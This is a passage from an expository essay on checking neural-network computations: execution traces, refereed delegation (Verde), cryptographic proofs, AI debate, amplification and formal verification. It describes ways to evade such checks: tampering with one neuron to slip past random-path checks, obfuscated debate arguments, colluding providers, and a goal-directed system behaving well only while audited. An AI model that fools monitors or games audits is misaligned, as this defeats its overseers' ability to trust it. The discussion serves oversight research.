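The philosopher George Boolos thought this mattered for the choice of a logic. In *Don't eliminate cut* (1984), he compares natural deduction, which allows lemmas, with the method of trees, which doesn't. He gives an inference whose proof takes about a page with lemmas, but which nobody could prove without them in the lifetime of the universe. Heck (2022), in *Explosion and Cut Required*, quotes his conclusion that "sustained ordinary reasoning" is impossible in a system where we can't appeal to results we have already established.

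These results weaken the view that length is the obstacle. Most of mathematics would be too long to write down if proofs couldn't cite earlier results by name, but nobody thinks this makes mathematics uncheckable. The shallow rewritings with exponential lower bounds have a similar restriction, because they allow at most a few layers of intermediate results. There is no good reason to restrict explanations of a network this way when we don't restrict proofs.

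### One draft or every possible draft

A trace is also short because it covers only one input, while a shallow re-expression covers all of them. If the lawyer moves a comma in her draft, the old trace no longer records how the evaluator scores it, and she needs a new one. She would need $2^{64}$ traces to cover every 64-bit input.

The gate clauses, unlike the trace, describe the circuit on every input, and there are only O(s) of them, but general questions about the circuit can still be hard to answer. Suppose the lawyer wants to know whether any contract with unlimited liability gets a score below 20, where a low score means low risk. She can add a few clauses that require unlimited liability and a score below 20, then ask whether any setting of the variables satisfies the whole formula. This is the satisfiability problem, which Cook and Levin proved is NP-complete, so there is probably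 no fast method that works in every case. Naming the gates keeps the description short, but answering a question about all inputs may still require a long search, although a clever proof sometimes settles it without one.

If the lawyer is vouching for the score of one contract, a trace covers exactly that case. But she needs a different document to approve the evaluator for next year's contracts, because past traces, however many she has, leave most possible contracts uncovered.

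### The length of a real trace

"Short" here means proportional to the number of gates, and real networks have a great many. One version of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, has 7 billion weights. To produce one token, the model multiplies nearly every weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, for a total of about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ operations. A person who checked one operation per second, day and night, would need about 440 years for one token. If the lawyer's contract has 5,000 tokens, checking them all would take her about 2.2 million years.

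She could use a trace with fewer lines, for example one per neuron instead of one per multiplication or addition. But to check each line she would have to multiply and add thousands of numbers, so the total work would stay the same.

A computer can check every line of the trace, but that takes about as much work as running the model again, so anyone who can do it could have run the model instead. A trace is much more useful if someone with very little computing power can use it to check the result.

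### A referee who redoes one operation

One way to arrange this is to have two parties run the same computation. The cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this idea, called refereed delegation, in a 2013 paper. If the parties report the same result, a referee accepts it. If they disagree, their traces must differ somewhere, and the referee only needs to find the first line where they do.

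Suppose that two parties compute the parity of the nine bits 101101001, and that one of them makes a mistake.

| Line | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | y₅ | y₆ | y₇ | y₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's trace | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's trace | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ann and Ben agree on the input and disagree on the last line. The referee asks both for line 4, where they agree, and then for line 6, where they disagree, so the first disagreement is on line 5 or 6. They also disagree on line 5, so the referee checks the step from line 4 to line 5 by computing $y_5$ from $y_4 = 1$ and the sixth bit, which is 1. Since 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, Ben's trace is wrong.

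Each round of this search halves the number of lines left to check, so eight lines took three rounds. The 14 billion lines computed for one token of the 7-billion-weight model take about 34. The referee then redoes a single multiplication or addition, which the lawyer could do with a pocket calculator.

Two refinements make the procedure safe. Each party first commits to a whole trace so that it can't change the trace during the search. It does this with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, and for which it is infeasible to find two inputs that give the same string. The party hashes each line of the trace, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until one string is left, forming a Merkle tree. It sends this final string to the referee, and can later reveal any one line with a few dozen hashes that prove the line was in the original trace.

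The other refinement is necessary because a gate may use values from anywhere earlier in the trace. The parties could agree on line 4 but disagree on line 2, which line 5 might also use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) solves this by attaching to each line a hash of all the lines before it. If the parties agree on a line and its hash, they agree on everything up to that point. In this version, the search goes neuron by neuron, and at the end the referee receives one neuron's weights and input values and recomputes its output.

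Anchuri and colleagues prove that the referee always accepts the correct claim if at least one party is honest, the hash function is secure, and everyone starts from an honest commitment to the model's weights. The referee doesn't need to know in advance which party is honest, or to understand the computation.

### Verde

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to training and running neural networks. A client pays several companies to train the same model but doesn't trust any particular one. The client can act as the referee. Verde narrows down a dispute in two phases.

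The first phase looks for the training step at which the companies diverged. Training is a long series of small updates to the weights, and the state after an update is a checkpoint. Hashing every checkpoint would be slow (about 15 seconds each for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model), so each company hashes them only at intervals. The referee compares the two lists of hashes and finds the first interval in which they differ. The companies then rerun that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints, and the procedure repeats until a single step remains. Verde has each company send its whole list at once, which is quicker than searching by halving when the list has fewer than 100 hashes. With 20 checkpoints at each level, a company reruns less than 6% of the training and stores a few hundred gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model. With 100, it reruns less than 1.1% but stores a few terabytes.

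The second phase looks inside that one step. Arun and colleagues represent the step as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplications. Each company sends a list of hashes, one for each operator, which covers the operator's type, its place in the graph, its inputs and its outputs. The referee first makes sure that this list matches the checkpoint hash from the first phase, so that nobody can switch stories, and then finds the first operator on which the lists differ. What happens next depends on the difference:

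- If the companies disagree about which operator belongs at that point or how it is connected, the referee consults the model that the client specified.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces the input back to its source. This is either the starting checkpoint or an earlier operator, and the companies have already agreed on both.
- If they agree on everything except an output, the referee runs that one operator on the agreed inputs.

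Only the last case requires real computation, about a hundredth of what it takes to run the model. That is still far more than one multiplication. If the referee can't do it, the parties can split the operator into smaller ones and continue the search.

All of this assumes that two honest companies would get the same numbers down to the last bit, but they often don't. Computers round the result of every operation on fractional numbers, so the order of the operations matters. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, $(1 + 10^8) - 10^8$ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while $1 + (10^8 - 10^8)$ gives 1. Different graphics processors add long sums in different orders, so their results differ slightly even if nobody cheats. A referee who looked for the first differing bit would accuse an honest company.

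Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of operators that always perform such operations in the same order. To multiply two matrices, a program has to compute many separate sums. RepOps lets the processor work on the separate sums in any order or in parallel, but within each sum it adds the terms one after another in a fixed sequence. This makes less use of the processor's ability to do things in parallel, so it takes longer. The table shows the extra time compared with standard software:

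| Model | Processor | Running the model | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

At least two companies do the work, so the total cost is at least double even without RepOps. Arun and colleagues estimate the total at less than ten times the cost of one ordinary run. As tested, RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and one graphics processor per company, which excludes the way large models usually run.

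Verde assumes that at least one party is honest. Among ten companies, it still gives the right answer if nine cheat, whereas a majority vote fails if six do. But if all ten cheat, the referee will accept a wrong result and find no evidence against the company that supplied it. Arun and colleagues note that companies could collude, or suffer the same fault because they rent the same data centre. The lawyer would have the same problem if both her providers had copied one faulty version of the software.

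### Proofs from a single provider

Cryptographic proofs remove the need for a second provider. With a SNARK, a type of short proof, a provider can convince a client that a computation followed its specification exactly. The client doesn't repeat the computation or see the trace. The guarantee depends on certain cryptographic problems being too hard for the provider to solve.

Making the proof is the difficult part, because every elementary step of the computation requires slow cryptographic operations. Anchuri and colleagues put the typical overhead at a thousand times the original computation or more, and Arun and colleagues put it at ten thousand times or more. In Anchuri and colleagues' tests on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, zkLLM, a system designed for language models, took 388.3 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof, which took 2.36 seconds to check.

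They propose a method that needs much less computation because it checks only a sample of the trace. The provider runs the model and commits to the values of its neurons with a Merkle tree. The client picks a random neuron in the output layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input. For each neuron on this path, the provider reveals the values and weights that feed into it, and the client checks that they produce the claimed output. On the same model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check took 12.44 milliseconds. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes.

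This speed comes with a weaker guarantee. The method mainly aims to catch a provider that runs a different model from the one it promised, perhaps a cheaper one. Such a substitution makes the values wrong in many places. When Anchuri and colleagues compared the basic version of Llama 2 with the version trained for chat, they found measurable differences in all 32 blocks of layers, small in the early ones and largest in the last. They also tried to forge traces, for instance by swapping the most and least likely next tokens and adjusting the inner values to fit, but every forgery left a detectable discrepancy.

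However, none of these attacks was designed to confine the damage to a few neurons. A cheating provider could change a single value and compute everything after it correctly. As with the tampered line in the parity trace, only the check on the altered neuron would fail, and every later check would pass. Anchuri and colleagues point out that if the widest layer has N neurons, a random path can't be guaranteed to catch such a change with a probability above 1/N. The Llama model has layers of at least 4,096 neurons. At a probability of 1 in 4,096, a client would need nearly 19,000 independent paths for a 99% chance of detection. They leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem. Their method makes more sense where a client sends many queries, or where a provider would face a heavy penalty for being caught once.

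| Method | Work for the provider | Work for the checker | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking every line | one run, with a record of each value | about as much as another run | none about the provider |
| Verde | two or more runs, each slowed by RepOps | nothing without a dispute, otherwise at most one operator | one honest provider, identical arithmetic, a secure hash function |
| zkLLM | 388.3 seconds for a proof | 2.36 seconds | hard cryptographic problems, a commitment to the right weights |
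| Random paths | one run plus a few milliseconds | 12.44 milliseconds | errors spread over many neurons, a secure hash function, a commitment to the right weights |

So a long trace need not stop the lawyer from checking the evaluator's run. If she had two providers and at least one was honest, she could settle a dispute over any token with about 34 questions and one sum. She would then know that the evaluator gives her draft a score of 31, but not whether 31 is a good measure of its risk.

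## The view that the obstacle is steps without human meaning

Suppose the lawyer's computer checks the whole trace and finds no error. She opens the file at random and reads that unit 3,071 is 0.82, because 1.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.82. She redoes the sum and gets the same result, but she is no closer to knowing whether her draft is risky. A colleague who had read the draft might have told her that it has no termination clause. The whole obstacle may be that the steps in the trace, unlike the colleague's statement, have no human meaning.

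### A sum and a reason

The lawyer can check either statement in a minute or two, but only her colleague's is useful to her. She can check it by reading the contract, and she knows it matters because a client who can't end an agreement may have to go on paying for years. She also knows the criticism would fail if, for example, a clause near the end imported the termination terms of an earlier agreement, or the contract were for a single delivery and there were nothing to terminate. She can argue about whether the omission should lower the draft's score by two points or twenty, and she will look for the same omission in the next contract.

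She can only redo the arithmetic in the sum. If the first weight were 1.3 instead of 1.4, unit 3,071 would output 0.77, and she has no opinion on whether that would make the evaluator better. Nobody else has one either, because the weight was set by training and nobody decided what the unit was for.

A step has human meaning if a competent person can state its content and judge it in terms of the subject matter. "There is no termination clause" is an example. The line about unit 3,071 could become one if somebody established that the unit's value is high when a contract is difficult to leave. Interpretability researchers look for descriptions of this kind, but a trace doesn't include them.

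### What a perfect trace certifies

Checking a trace line by line is an execution check, which shows that a machine carried out a computation as specified. A correctness check shows that the answer is true or good, whatever computation produced it.

For the parity chain, checking the execution also checks the answer, because we know what the answer should be and can prove that a chain of XOR gates produces it. But suppose an engineer puts an OR gate where the first XOR gate belongs. The two gates differ only when both inputs are 1. On the input 1111, the trace becomes $y_1 = 1$, $y_2 = 0$, $y_3 = 1$. Each line follows from the gate that is actually there, so the execution check passes, but the answer "odd" is wrong because 1111 has four 1s. The engineer can find the fault without counting all the bits, because $y_1$ has a meaning. It should be 1 only when exactly one of the first two bits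 is 1, and an OR gate doesn't guarantee that.

Nobody can inspect unit 3,071 in this way. Every line would also pass in a trace from a network with random weights, or from one whose trainer had doctored the examples so that contracts with a certain supplier always score as safe.

We can put numbers on how much a perfect trace is worth. Let E be the event that the machine ran the network faithfully. Then

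$$P(\text{right}) = P(E)\,P(\text{right} \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(\text{right} \mid \text{not } E).$$

Suppose the lawyer thinks that a network with these weights scores drafts like hers correctly 80% of the time when it runs without error, that one run in a hundred goes wrong, and that a run that goes wrong still gives the right score 10% of the time. Before any check, her confidence is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 79.3%. A perfect trace rules out an error in the run and raises her confidence to 80%. Checking more lines can't raise it further unless she also learns something about contracts from them, because 80% is how much she trusts the weights.

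A judge can check that a computation was executed correctly while reading very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge who watches two debaters. One writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and the other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only the location of that gate, its value and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates this takes at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, so a trillion gates require about 43. The paper suggests that people could therefore oversee even complex tasks with very few judgments. However, its model assumes that everybody has agreed in advance on the function to compute. The lawyer and her provider can agree on the evaluator's circuit, and so settle what the evaluator outputs, but they have no agreed circuit for how risky a contract is.

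She might not need reasons if the evaluator had a good enough record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. If experienced lawyers audited 300 of the evaluator's scores, chosen at random, and found none seriously wrong, she could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all its scores are seriously wrong. Unlike a trace, an audit like this can raise the 80% figure. A trace then becomes useful too, because it establishes that the audited network is the one that scored her draft.

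This is a good answer when cases are numerous, similar and quickly settled. Contract risk is harder, since a bad clause may do no damage for ten years and a new statute can make the old record irrelevant. To rule out a disastrous error that occurs once in 10,000 contracts, the auditors would need about 30,000 clean cases. A capable system with its own goals could also behave well while people were auditing it, and its record would look the same as an honest system's. Even if the record is excellent, the lawyer needs to know something about her draft itself to tell whether it is one of the exceptions.

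### A crowd that runs a Turing machine

Researchers in AI alignment met the same problem when they asked what a large group of people could accomplish if each contributed only a little. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the research non-profit Ought, describes hypothetical workers who each have 15 minutes and can pass questions to one another. A worker who has to multiply 351 by 5,019 can ask others for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then add the two answers and 5,019. Workers can also exchange pointers, which are labels for data too large to show anyone in full, and can pass a pointer on without looking at the data.

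The taxonomy then notes that such a group can compute anything a computer can. For example, the workers could act out a universal Turing machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it. Each worker carries out one step and needs to see only the current location on the tape. The instructions can be very short. In 1962, Marvin Minsky found a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, so its rules fit in a table of 28 entries.

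A crowd like this could run the contract evaluator. Each worker would read a symbol, look up the rule, write a symbol and then leave. After a very long time, the crowd would produce the number 31. Every worker could confirm that they had followed the rules, but none would know that the job had anything to do with contracts. If training had made the evaluator favour one supplier, the crowd would reproduce the favouritism exactly, because the workers would only be doing what the hardware does, more slowly.

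This was a problem for the proposal that Ought was studying. Paul Christiano, whose work the taxonomy mostly reviews, wanted to build powerful systems out of many small contributions by people, or by AI systems that imitate people. The hope behind this approach, called amplification, was that honest and careful contributors would make the whole system trustworthy. In the Turing-machine crowd, their honesty guarantees only that the program runs correctly. Whether the program does anything good depends on whoever wrote it. The crowd has unlimited computing power but provides no oversight, because its members never use their own judgment about the subject.

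Ought also describes a less extreme case, in which each worker does their best with what they can see and makes no apparent mistake, but the result is still bad because nobody sees the whole. A possible remedy is a command called "reflect", which turns the record of the computation into data that workers can ask questions about, such as how much effort went into each kind of task. The taxonomy concedes that understanding a large computation piece by piece may be as hard as any other complex problem, so the group may already need this ability before it can use reflection to acquire it.

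### What Christiano asks for instead

Christiano's own design, meta-execution, also breaks work into tiny pieces. Each task becomes the question "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 points to a description of the situation. That description consists of further pointers, down to single words and letters if necessary. Workers answer the question by asking smaller ones, and none of them has to look at the whole input, which protects them from text designed to manipulate its reader.

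A worker in the Turing-machine crowd sees just as little, but a worker in meta-execution sees a question in ordinary language and has to decide what answer would be helpful. If the task is to translate a sentence, a worker might have to say whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom, or list its plausible meanings. These steps mean something to a person, and whoever takes one can notice if something is wrong with it.

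Christiano accepts that splitting up a task can make the result worse. Someone who has learned to translate from thousands of examples may only be able to use that skill on whole sentences. A group that splits a sentence up will translate it less well, and after enough splitting it may be able to do little more than consult a dictionary. The evaluator also learned to score contracts from examples, so we should expect to lose some of its skill when we split up its work.

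How much would an overseer have to know to make up for this? In Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality*, the standard is that the overseer knows whatever the computation knows. We find out what the overseer believes by asking it questions in English. We can ascribe beliefs to the computation by any reasonable method, for example by working out what a chess program must believe about the value of a pawn if it is trying to win. Let $\mathbb{E}^1$ stand for the overseer's expectations, $\mathbb{E}^2$ for the computation's, and $\mathbb{E}$ for those of a person deciding whom to trust. The overseer dominates the computation, from that person's point of view, if

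$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}^1[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}^1, \mathbb{E}^2)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the person learns that the overseer expects X to be 10 and the computation expects it to be 20. If the condition holds, the person will expect 10, because the overseer has already allowed for anything useful in the computation's estimate. A method of oversight is universal if it can dominate any computation, given resources that depend on the computation's complexity. Christiano is mainly interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than what they oversee.

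The Turing-machine crowd falls far short of this. If someone asked the workers in English whether the client can leave the contract early, none of them would know, even if the numbers on the tape depended on the answer.

Christiano gives the example of a program that makes predictions by simulating, atom by atom, a room with a person named Alice in it. Anyone with a computer can recheck each line of the simulation. The lines may determine a great deal about Alice, but none of them refers to her. To learn about her, the overseer would have to search for what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, a statement of how positions of atoms relate to facts about people, and test it against what the overseer already knows. Christiano hopes that this would not be much harder than finding the physical model.

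Christiano worries more about methods that work although nobody can explain why. In his example, a forecaster fills in a table in which each entry can be read as the probability that two events both happen. Certain entries have to be consistent with one another, and the forecaster picks the table with the largest determinant among those that meet these constraints. There is an argument of sorts for why this should give good forecasts, but finding it may be harder than finding the method, and an understandable version may be much longer. He doesn't expect every good method to have such an argument. The overseer would have to learn from the forecaster's record that the method works, and also work out which event each row refers to. Christiano thinks none of the practical designs he lists would be universal without further mechanisms.

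### Concepts that no single unit carries

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave a general account of this gap in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988). He distinguished the part of the mind that follows instructions in words, such as a recipe, from the part responsible for fluent skills, which he called the intuitive processor. He proposed that a concept in the intuitive processor corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. The activity of one unit is therefore subconceptual, meaning that it lies below the level of the concepts we use to describe the task.

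Smolensky's example was a small network that answered questions about an electric circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance goes up. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always answered as though it were applying Ohm's law. But no unit or connection contained the law, and with less time or an inconsistent question, the network's behaviour departed from the law. Smolensky compared descriptions in terms of concepts to Newtonian mechanics, which closely approximates quantum mechanics within certain limits. He hypothesised that the intuitive processor has no complete, formal and precise description at the conceptual level.

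If that is true of the contract evaluator, the only exact account of it is in terms of units, which means nothing to the lawyer, and any account in terms of clauses and liabilities is only approximately true. Smolensky also explained why people put knowledge into words even when their skills don't depend on it. Many people can share knowledge in that form, they can agree on whether a conclusion follows from it, and a beginner can apply it. A trace has these advantages too, but only for someone who wants to know about the sums the evaluator computed.

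The philosopher Stephen Stich had made a related distinction ten years earlier, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. Subdoxastic states help produce our beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. Linguists suppose, for example, that speakers of English store rules of grammar that lead them to judge one sentence acceptable and another not. According to Stich, these states differ from beliefs because the speaker has no conscious access to them and can't use them in most reasoning. Suppose a speaker believes that if a certain rule is correct, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Storing that rule won't lead the speaker to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken.

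A trace gives the lawyer access to all the evaluator's inner states. She can read that unit 3,071 is 0.82 and even memorise it. But this fact remains isolated in Stich's other sense, because she can't combine it with anything she knows about contracts to reach a further conclusion.

She can check her colleague's remark about the termination clause by reading the contract, so she doesn't have to trust the neurons that produced it. The remark would be a good reason even if he had made a lucky guess. This answers the objection that it seems unfair to demand a meaningful account of every step from a network when she accepts reasons from him, though nobody has inspected his billions of neurons.

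People's reasons are often poor reports of what went on in their heads. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers had to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

So the objection is partly right. Reasons end in judgments that people make without being able to say how, such as seeing that a clause is missing. Reasons are still useful because competent readers make these judgments reliably and mostly agree on them. The lawyer could therefore do without a meaningful trace if someone gave her a separate argument for the score, made up of steps she can judge, even if the evaluator reached it in a completely different way.

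*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation, put in a form people can judge, may have far too many steps for an AI to write out, even when a form another AI could judge is quite short. A trace is of manageable length partly because its steps don't have to mean anything to people.

### Arguments in which every step reads well

If someone does produce an argument with meaningful steps, a worse problem arises. In AI debate, two systems defend opposite answers to a question too hard for the human judge. Each can attack a step in the other's argument, and they break the disputed step into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can decide. The idea is that a false conclusion must rest on a false step, and that the honest debater will point to it.

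In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, including one about an iceberg and another about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had failed at least one easy physics question, so they couldn't just solve the problems themselves. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

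Their recipe works even in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "if A, then F". Together these imply F. The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. When challenged on A, the debater picks another uncertain statement B and claims both "if B, then A" and "if that conditional is true, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The same trick works on the claim "if A, then F".

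After k rounds there are $2^k$ claims, and exactly one of them is false. Ten rounds give 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks ten of them has about a 1% chance of finding the false one. Twenty rounds give more than a million. The debater is better off not knowing where the error is.

Barnes and Christiano also use the number RSA-2048, which has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. A primality test quickly shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Both claims are easy to understand. But if an opponent could always say which claim was false as the debater kept splitting the range, the opponent could factor the number. Much of modern encryption relies on such numbers being very hard to factor.

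Unlike an honest party in refereed delegation, the honest debater has no correct values to check the steps against, and can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

An honest debater defending a true conclusion with a long argument is in much the same position. Barnes and Christiano partly worked out two honest arguments and found around 30 steps in less than half of the tree of claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. If 30 independent steps are each 99% certain, the chance that all hold is 74%.

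Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool anyone for long, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find the flaw means little. The honest debater could not point to anything similar in the physics arguments, but these come from a small number of debates, and nobody tested systematically whether fresh experts could find the errors. Barnes and Christiano conclude more broadly that an expert can often be justified in 90% confidence without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify in any reasonable time. The expert may rely on concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust them because of long experience.

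### Harmless parts and harmful wholes

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues more generally that being able to judge a system's parts isn't enough reason to trust the whole. He understands transistors, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for it, and how to program and train a neural network in the resulting language. Although he understands all these pieces and how they connect, he doesn't understand what a trained network is doing. Similarly, someone could check that each logic gate does nothing suspicious while a program runs, but this would do almost nothing to stop the program from behaving maliciously.

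Giving each step a human meaning doesn't remove the problem. Suppose clause 4 of a contract lets the supplier change its prices on 30 days' notice, and clause 11 lets the customer leave on 90 days' notice. A lawyer might approve either clause on its own, but together they let the supplier charge whatever it likes for 60 days before the customer can leave. Christiano gives an example from amplification in which one worker answers what the user wants and another answers which action would best achieve it. Each question is harmless on its own, but together the workers may have built a system that pursues a possibly mistaken idea of the user's wishes without checking with the user.

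Some of Wentworth's readers replied that engineers regularly make enormous systems understandable by choosing parts that interact in simple ways. This is consistent with Wentworth's argument, which implies only that someone has to examine the interactions as well as the parts. Checking each step separately doesn't cover the interactions.

### Debates that allow for an unknown flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, answers a question and splits her answer into a few subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities. In each round, Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. Bob then gives probabilities for the subclaims, and Alice wins or loses in proportion to the gap between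 his old estimate and the one his new probabilities imply. She then picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process with it. In the last round, Bob's probability is compared with a human judgment.

In the RSA example, Bob can say there is a 50% chance that only the claim about small factors is false, and a 50% chance that only the claim about large factors is false. He is then certain that Alice's conclusion is wrong, but has no idea which claim is false. Alice doesn't know either, so she can't predict whether each of his probabilities is too high or too low, and on average she gains nothing from her bets.

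The main theorem has two halves. For the first, suppose that Alice knows the correct answer to every subclaim and can split the question in a stable way, and let d be the number of levels of splitting. If she is honest, her expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors: if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρε. The second half applies to any Alice, honest or not. For every strategy of hers, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average payoff to at most

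$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where η is as small as we like. Bob's strategy may consult Alice's, and it needs a circuit of size proportional to $q2^{3q}nd^2/\eta^2$ for inputs of length n and q subclaims at a time. Because of the exponential factor, q has to be small.

The limit on a dishonest Alice doesn't depend on stability. She loses if she can only offer an unstable argument, so the protocol may reject true answers, but it is safe to use when nobody knows whether stable arguments exist. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so it gives debaters a reason to be honest in training but doesn't certify the verdict on a particular contract. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the theorem by changing the definition of stability.

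How much this helps depends on the shape of the argument:

| What the conclusion requires | ρ |
|---|---|
| a majority of studies, when two thirds are in favour | 4 |
| a majority of 99 studies, when 50 are in favour | 50 |
| every one of n steps | n |

If two thirds of the studies are in favour, an adversary must overturn a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to reverse the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. When every step has to hold, a single error in any step is enough to overturn the conclusion.

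A trace has the least favourable shape. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat it as a series of halvings, in which a block of steps is correct if both halves are, so ρ is 2 at each level. Fourteen billion lines take 34 halvings, and $2^{34}$ is about 17 billion, so this saves nothing over searching every line. Some of the lawyer's questions have the same shape. A contract is enforceable only if there was an offer, an acceptance and several other things, so one missing element makes it unenforceable. By contrast, whether a contract is unfavourable overall depends on many features, and an error about one of them rarely changes the answer.

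*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice also states an answer to each subclaim. Bob either demonstrates that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice's original answer to a question is wrong, he catches her on that question with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, whatever she does. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the argument is three levels deep and ρ is 4, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her per debate, while a full search would cover 970,299 claims.

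They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only question the human judge, with no access to how the judge reaches the answers. When even the best way of splitting up a question has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every step, and the final questions are all different, finding a flaw reliably takes on the order of $\rho^d$ human judgments. Meaningful steps are therefore not enough for a long chain of deductions in which every step has to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest treating such chains separately. Debaters could argue about claims that rest on plenty of uncertain evidence, and for mathematical claims they could supply proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer, rather than a person, checks every step.

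## The view that steps need no human meaning if the claim is precise

On this view, only the final claim needs a human meaning, and the lawyer may have been asking too much of the steps. She could accept a proof in Lean without understanding any of it except the statement it proves, as long as she trusted the program that checked it. Someone writes a specification of what the evaluator must do, one program searches for a proof that the evaluator meets it, and another checks the proof. Even if the proof contains a million lines about unit 3,071 and its neighbours, the statement it proves is about contracts.

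In 1949, Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials meets its specification. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recounts how he proved a lemma for each instruction and then joined the lemmas into a proof about the whole program. His specification was exact because mathematics already defines the factorial. Specifications for neural networks usually cover less. One of Albarghouthi's examples requires an aircraft's collision-avoidance network to turn right if another aircraft approaches from the left. A specification like this can be a computer file. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between verification programs in which the organisers used one standard format for the networks and another for the specifications.

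The lawyer wouldn't have to trust the program that found the proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that these programs are usually too complex to verify, but a separate proof checker can be simple enough to verify.

### One run and every run

A trace, or a cryptographic proof of inference, supports a claim about a single run: on this draft, the evaluator outputs 31. The lawyer also wanted to know whether any contract with unlimited liability scores below 20. If N is the evaluator and A is the set of contracts with unlimited liability, the two claims are

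$$N(x_0) = 31 \qquad\text{and}\qquad N(x) \ge 20 \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } A.$$

If the claim about every contract is false, a single counterexample and the evaluator's trace on it are a short proof of that, whereas a proof that the claim is true has to rule out every possible counterexample.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) studies this problem for ReLU networks. The task is to decide whether any input meets a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. The problem is in NP because, once one guesses whether each ReLU is on or off, the remaining conditions are all linear, and linear programming can check them in polynomial time.

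To see why the problem is also NP-hard, we can build a logical formula out of ReLUs. The sum

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)$$

is the distance from x to ½, so requiring it to equal ½ forces x to be 0 or 1. The clause "a or not b or c" becomes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-a-(1-b)-c\big),$$

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Anyone who could always tell whether such a network has an input that makes every clause equal 1 could solve the satisfiability problem. Where a construction needs a neuron that passes on a number z unchanged, *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) replaces it with two ReLUs, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

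How would one prove that no input violates a specification? Take a network with one input and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(2 − x), and suppose the specification requires y to be at least 2. A verifier can split the problem into cases:

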